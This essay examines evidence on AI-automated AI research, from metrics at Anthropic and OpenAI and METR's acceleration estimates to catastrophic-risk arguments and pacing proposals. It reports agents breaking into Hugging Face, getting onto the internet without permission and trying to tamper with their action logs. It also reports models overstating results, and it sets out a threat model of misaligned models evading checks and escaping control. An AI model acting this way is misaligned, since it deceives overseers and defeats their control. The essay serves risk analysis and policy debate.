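In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* in the newsletter Understanding AI. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year when, after one upgrade, they began answering long-standing questions one after another, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

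The same month, Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The index consists of real paid freelance projects, and the score is the share on which the AI's work is at least as good as a human professional's. Fable fell short of that standard on almost three projects in five. The best AI scored 2.5 percent in October 2025, so this gap may close soon.

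An AI with this mixture of abilities has no single date on which it passed human intelligence, so the starting point for "soon after" depends on the ability chosen. AI passed humans at chess 29 years ago and on the Riemann hypothesis two weeks ago, and it hasn't yet passed them at freelance work.

Whether the claim is true can depend on when AI counts as having passed human intelligence. If beating people at one ability is enough, the claim has already failed, because superintelligence did not follow soon after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. If AI must beat people at every ability, the claim is true almost by definition. By the time AI catches up with people at its worst skill, it will probably be far ahead of them at most others, so superintelligence could arrive before AI counts as having passed human intelligence.

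Counting from skill at AI research avoids both problems, but research is a mixture of abilities too. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the exact multiple depends on how much room for improvement the original code left, and that nobody should expect a similar gain in real training runs.

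Claude was much less impressive at deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course, and showed Claude only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, acted as judge and preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

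Even some engineering is still too hard for AI. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. So AI is surpassing AI researchers one skill at a time, as it is people in other fields.

### How much of the research does AI do?

By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. That share is measured in lines and excludes throwaway scripts and experimental code. The company's leaders put it at 90 percent or more with those included. The figure doesn't show who decided that the code was worth writing or how much the code contributed to a better model.

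Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but research did not go eight times as fast. METR (2026) suggests several reasons in a July note. AI may write more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function. Much of the new code is also code nobody would have bothered to write before, and it may be only 5 to 20 percent as valuable as normal code. Research needs computing power as well as labour, so METR guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for research as a whole to go twice as fast.

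Anthropic's other main figure measures something closer to what the loop requires. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also tracks how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

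If that 26 percent of the work took no human time and the rest went on as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. AI's share can also rise without reducing the researchers' own workload, if the total includes jobs that people would not have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of software error. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic gives it as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened.

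OpenAI instead measures how long its AI agents run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. An agent is an AI that carries out a task over many steps, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. This includes the time of agents that other agents launched, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The figure doesn't measure results, since ten agents that spend an hour on the same bug and fail to fix it add ten hours to the total. It does show that habits have changed quickly, because until June OpenAI's agents had run for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked.

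OpenAI's less famous numbers are more useful for judging how close AI is to improving itself without human help. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had to step in at least once. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. The numbers fit that description, which is well short of an AI that runs its own research.

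Both companies also use AI to judge whether their AI's work succeeded. This lets them score huge numbers of sessions, but an AI judge may miss the same mistakes that a similar AI missed while doing the work.

### Can AI invent a better method?

AI has done badly in outside tests of originality. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

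Epoch AI also tested two newer models. They did better but did not fully solve the task, and their training data already included the human method. Tests of invention become less useful over time because well-known discoveries enter the training data of later models, and nobody can then tell whether a model worked out a solution or reproduced one it was trained on.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering without help, but those researchers rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample, and people who have worked on a question for a long time may be hard to satisfy. Still, we would expect these failures if AI were good at running experiments but poor at deciding which ones matter.

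Anthropic had better results with an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak AI can supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

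Epoch AI set a much higher standard than Anthropic did. Anthropic compared its agents with two people who had a week, while Epoch AI compared the models it tested with a successful invention picked from everything the field had recently tried. Most human researchers would fail that test too, so an AI could do badly on it and still be as good as a typical researcher.

How much the failures matter depends on where progress comes from. Anthropic and Clark think most progress comes from many small steps rather than rare big ideas. If they are right, AI could speed up research a great deal without passing Epoch AI's test. But an intelligence explosion is supposed to deliver many years' worth of progress, and progress on that scale also depends on the rare big ideas.

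### Progress has sped up, but why?

The best evidence on the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index 1.9 times as fast as they did before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

That range understates the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other ways of analysing the tests give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear right answers, so the models may have improved less at messier work.

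METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI assistance alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, the same figure that Lifland and colleagues use. Staff told METR that this speedup comes mainly from AI that helps people, with little so far from AI that works alone. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish broadly agrees, saying in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

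Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. They also couldn't have found the continuing acceleration themselves, because it appears only when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for one jump, with Mythos, and no other change in the rate of progress.

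METR and Anthropic also interpreted the same private data differently. METR said that the risk report Anthropic published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

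OpenAI's progress also sped up in 2026, but the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. The causes may differ between the two companies, or one company may be wrong about them. Both accounts could also be correct, because OpenAI was explaining how well its models predict text, while METR was explaining test scores.

The pace of progress has nearly doubled before without AI systems doing the research. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time companies started to build reasoning models. That looks like a single step up, after which progress was fast but roughly steady. METR's baseline period starts in March 2024, so the recent acceleration comes on top of the earlier one. It could be another single step or the start of a continuing rise in the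 pace.

### Kaplan on better algorithms

An explosion driven by software is possible only if better methods can produce large gains without ever larger machines. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) offers evidence that they can. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4 that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in what models can do in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each, including some that were the most capable in the world when they came out. Public estimates of the computation used in training had usually been too high.

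He also published Anthropic's figures for *pretraining loss*, in reply to OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who had released his own company's two weeks earlier. During pretraining, a model learns to predict a vast amount of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues that the loss tracks a model's underlying intelligence. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in writing, and models below 0.8 brought the recent advances in mathematics and computer security.

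Kaplan's figures show how much this number can miss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, lists them next to each model's score on Anthropic's capability index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The loss barely changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the score rose by 22 points. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of the others but scores well below o3, so the new way of training raised the score more than better prediction did.

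This makes a software-driven loop more plausible, since AI systems doing research could supply better methods. But people made most of the advances Kaplan describes, so this isn't evidence that AI has supplied many yet. His figure of 10^26 operations also covers only the training of a single model, not the experiments that led to it. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the evidence that companies use far more of it on experiments than on final training runs. Training runs that need less computing power therefore don't show that a fixed stock of chips could support an intelligence explosion.

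### What would an explosion look like from outside?

The clearest sign of an intelligence explosion would be the pace of progress doubling repeatedly, at ever shorter intervals. With Chan and colleagues' values for the standard growth equation, and AI doing all the research, the pace doubles after about eight months, again after four more, and again after another two. If progress is fast but steady, the pace may double once and then stay at that level. METR has measured one doubling of the pace. A second by the middle of 2027 would be much stronger evidence of an explosion than the first, though even an observer with perfect information might need many months to be sure.

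The acceleration would also have to continue without a matching increase in chips and staff. AI companies are adding both quickly, which can speed up progress even without a feedback loop. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain what it saw at Anthropic, so this sign may be partly present. However, training is only one use of computing power.

Another sign would be AI that chooses the research as well as carrying it out. AI could write all the code while people still picked every experiment, and the pace of research would then depend on how fast they could pick. Anthropic already finds that AI writes code faster than people can review it. If agents began to do most of the planning at OpenAI, or if researchers rarely had to step in during long tasks, that would be stronger evidence than any further rise in agent-workdays.

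The time between a model and the next one it helped to build should also shrink. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Kaplan's charts include a newer one from November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the charts, describes it as a marked jump over Fable 5.2. New models every month or two don't necessarily mean very short rounds, because a company can develop several models side by side. The dates alone don't show how much each model contributed to the next.

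Much of the information needed to look for these signs is missing:

- Companies don't publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents. Chan and colleagues say that researchers need this to estimate the returns to research effort.
- Kaplan and Pachocki plot loss against time. Without the computing power behind each model, outsiders can't separate better methods from bigger machines.
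- Only Anthropic has let METR study its acceleration in this depth. Google says that it uses AI in almost all coding and technical design work, "to different degrees", which gives no share to track.
- The best models are outgrowing the tests. METR could say only that Mythos Preview handles software tasks of "at least" 16 hours. The problem has become serious enough to appear in the title of a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

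Toner and colleagues conclude that the existing evidence is not enough to forecast automated AI research, and that nearly all of it depends on what companies choose to release. Anthropic has released less than METR wanted because, McCandlish says, publishing exactly what is driving the speed-up could show others how to go faster.

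## Why does the length of the interval matter for catastrophic risk?

The interval matters because many of the things that keep a new technology safe take a fixed amount of time. Engineers find some faults only after months of use, legislatures debate a law before they pass it, and factories need time to make vaccines. Suppose developers take six months to find a serious fault in an AI model. If a new generation of AI appears every two years, they can fix the fault long before they build the next one. But if generations are only a month apart, they will have built six more by the time they find the fault, and the faulty model will have helped build the first.

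A short interval also means fewer warnings. AI of middling power can misbehave visibly without doing irreparable damage, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work separately on security tests. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face for private information and tried to tamper with the record of their actions. According to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that such "warning shots" had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on a slower pace.

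How useful a warning is depends on how soon the next, more dangerous system follows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, feared that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. If AI progressed ten times as fast as he assumed, that interval would shrink to three to five weeks. Outside investigators took about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure to publish even a brief account of what the agents had done.

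Faster progress can also turn a small lead into a large one. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that models anyone can download were four months behind the best closed ones. If the leaders progressed ten times as fast and the delay stayed at four months, the gap would equal forty months of progress at today's pace.

### Threats that arrive before the protection

Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would increase the danger from AI in three ways: society could fail to keep up, people could lose control of AI, and the checks on powerful people and states could erode.

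The argument about society is that if AI research speeds up, AI will sooner be able to help with biological attacks and cyberattacks or replace large numbers of workers. People then have less time to agree not to develop the most dangerous abilities, or to prepare for the ones that are developed anyway.

A short interval does the most harm where AI speeds up the threat more than the protection. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. The order of discoveries matters too, since AI that can help make a pathogen might arrive before developers know how to stop people from misusing it.

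In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse extend this argument from weapons to political decisions. They expect people to face hard-to-reverse choices in rapid succession, including what rights digital beings should have and who may claim resources in space. They don't think people can leave all of these choices to later, wiser AI.

Most of this risk depends on the speed of the transition. A slow one would still produce dangerous weapons, but governments with thirty years' notice could build vaccine factories and write laws before they needed them.

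### Losing control

The argument about control is a longer chain:

1. AI takes over more of the research, so people see fewer of the steps and lose the expertise to judge them.
2. Developers come to rely on AI to check AI, although nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.
3. A misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, passes the checks and corrupts the training of its successors.
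4. Some of these successors get out of the company's computers and form networks that are hard to shut down and that act against human interests.
5. In the worst case, humanity loses its influence over the future or dies out.

Speed makes the early steps more likely. If AI did a month's research every day, a company that insisted on human review would fall far behind one that didn't. Speed also leaves less time to discover a misaligned model before it has trained its successors.

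But the same chain of events could unfold over decades. Companies could hand over research one task at a time, each for a good reason, until nobody understood how the newest models were built. A slow transition prevents this only if people use the time to learn how to check AI that is more capable than they are. Recently, models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. The risk therefore depends on how fast safety research advances relative to AI's abilities, and a longer interval gives safety research a chance to catch up.

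### Power without checks

Courts, rival companies and foreign governments can no longer restrain a powerful actor once it can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre them. Chan and colleagues describe how a state with a modest lead in military research could use an intelligence explosion to make that lead decisive, for example in cyberspace. Its rivals might foresee this and threaten or attack it first. A war could therefore start before superintelligence existed, because one side believed the other was about to build it.

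Within a country, a small group with secret access to the best AI could use it to manipulate key decision-makers. In the longer run, AI could also replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and officials can refuse to falsify a vote count, but a government that had automated both jobs would not need their cooperation.

The danger from a sudden lead depends heavily on speed, since rivals with years to respond can usually copy the leader. Automating the state would be just as dangerous if it happened slowly. A government that replaced its soldiers and clerks over thirty years would remove the same check on its power as one that replaced them quickly, perhaps with less public alarm, because no single year would bring a dramatic change.

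### Does slow adoption protect people?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case against this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a technology affects the world only as fast as people and organisations can put it to use. Factory owners, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise production. If AI spreads in the same way, a sudden jump in its abilities would change the world gradually, and people would have time to adapt.

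This reply is strong for harms that depend on adoption. Mass unemployment requires thousands of employers to reorganise their work, and a new weapon may need a new factory. Chan and colleagues partly concede this, accepting that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much.

The reply is much weaker for harms that don't depend on customers adopting the AI. A developer can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready, so the loop can run inside one company while the rest of the economy barely changes. At least one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was a prerelease model. Attackers can also use AI against people who haven't adopted it, and slow adoption can make those people more vulnerable, because an attacker can use a new model immediately while a hospital may take months to install the update that would have kept the attacker out.

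Abilities can also spread from the leading developers to their rivals, and Chan and colleagues accept that this could help preserve checks on power. It would do so only if the rivals accelerated too, because even a constant four-month delay becomes more serious as progress speeds up. However, if everyone can download a model that finds flaws in software, no single state has a monopoly on it, but criminals have it too.

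### Can AI speed up the defences?

Another reply is that an intelligence explosion would also accelerate safety research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others have built carelessly or use maliciously. Anthropic's agents have outperformed two human researchers on one problem in AI safety, which is some evidence for this, though the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

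The reply is strongest where people can check the result quickly. If AI finds a flaw in a program and writes a fix, engineers can test whether the fix works. In computer security, AI could therefore speed up defence as much as attack, at least for organisations that install fixes promptly. In biology, defence would still have to wait for factories and clinics.

AI's help with safety research is weakest in judging whether AI is trustworthy. Suppose developers ask a model to invent a test for hidden goals. If the model has such goals, it has a reason to design a test that it would pass. Developers could compare its work with that of other models or with simple cases they already understand, but each check takes time, and models from the same company may share a fault.

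### Proposals to lengthen the interval

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that eventually had more than 1,200 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They asked for this because, they said, every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

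The letter asked for the means to slow automated research but did not call for a slowdown, which made it easier for people who disagreed about the danger to sign. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

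Amodei, who also signed, went further in September by calling for slower progress. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying them for safety to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Today's models show the relevant faults, and he believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, a longer interval reduces risk more than a later start does, because researchers learn most from AI that is already close to the dangerous level.

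On November 30 Amodei proposed laws to create that time. They would require risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies and limits on the pace of progress. The most direct measure is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for now. Anthropic has also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

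Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost laughably inadequate. He supposes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, Claude would need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total between a year and a year and a half, about as much time as Amodei says he wants. Both totals are upper limits, because older models could continue the research during each wait.

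A 90-day wait between rounds of improvement allows at most about four rounds a year. But each round could still be large, and the wait ends after 90 days whether or not anyone has made the model safer.

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit on capability instead. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the main criterion for the first would be whether people can still monitor what the AI is doing. The length of the interval would then depend on safety research, and it could be short if the research went well. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

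This plan needs a good measure of capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, which is the pretraining loss on a different scale, alongside other tests. The loss barely changed between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its far more capable o3, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed that advance. The plan also needs a clear safety standard. When OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki first proposed common limits on November 22, he did not specify what developers would have to achieve, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

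### The case against these plans

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to keep competitors out. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes him arguing that assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb but the makers of many small custom models can't. In September, Vice President JD Vance similarly said that the companies' pleas for regulation seemed "a bit of a Trojan horse" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*).

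Legislators could reduce the burden on small firms by exempting them. One bill before Congress, the Frontier Act, already ties its requirements to a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The drawback of exemptions is that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter, according to Axios.

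Sacks's charge is about the companies' motives and who would lose out, so it doesn't show that a fast explosion would be safe. But it is relevant to the concentration of power. Rules that left only two or three companies able to build advanced AI might lower the risk of losing control of it but raise the risk that a few people gain too much power. Chan and colleagues support tools for pacing, but warn that a government could abuse badly designed ones to slow every company except its favourite.

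Sacks also asked why companies need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). They don't need it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported pauses or delays. But a company that waits alone loses part of its lead. Two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead if rivals never waited, which is a reason to expect voluntary waits to stay short.

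Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who says that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't approve models one by one, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do. They fear that companies would continue as dangerously as before, but with official approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. Amodei rejects even a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

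China is a problem for the milder plans too. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, according to Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He wants to keep advanced chips from China in the meantime, and thinks a shared speed limit on self-improvement would be much harder to negotiate than a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The agreement American companies signed at the White House on September 29 is voluntary, and by early December Congress had passed no law to slow them.
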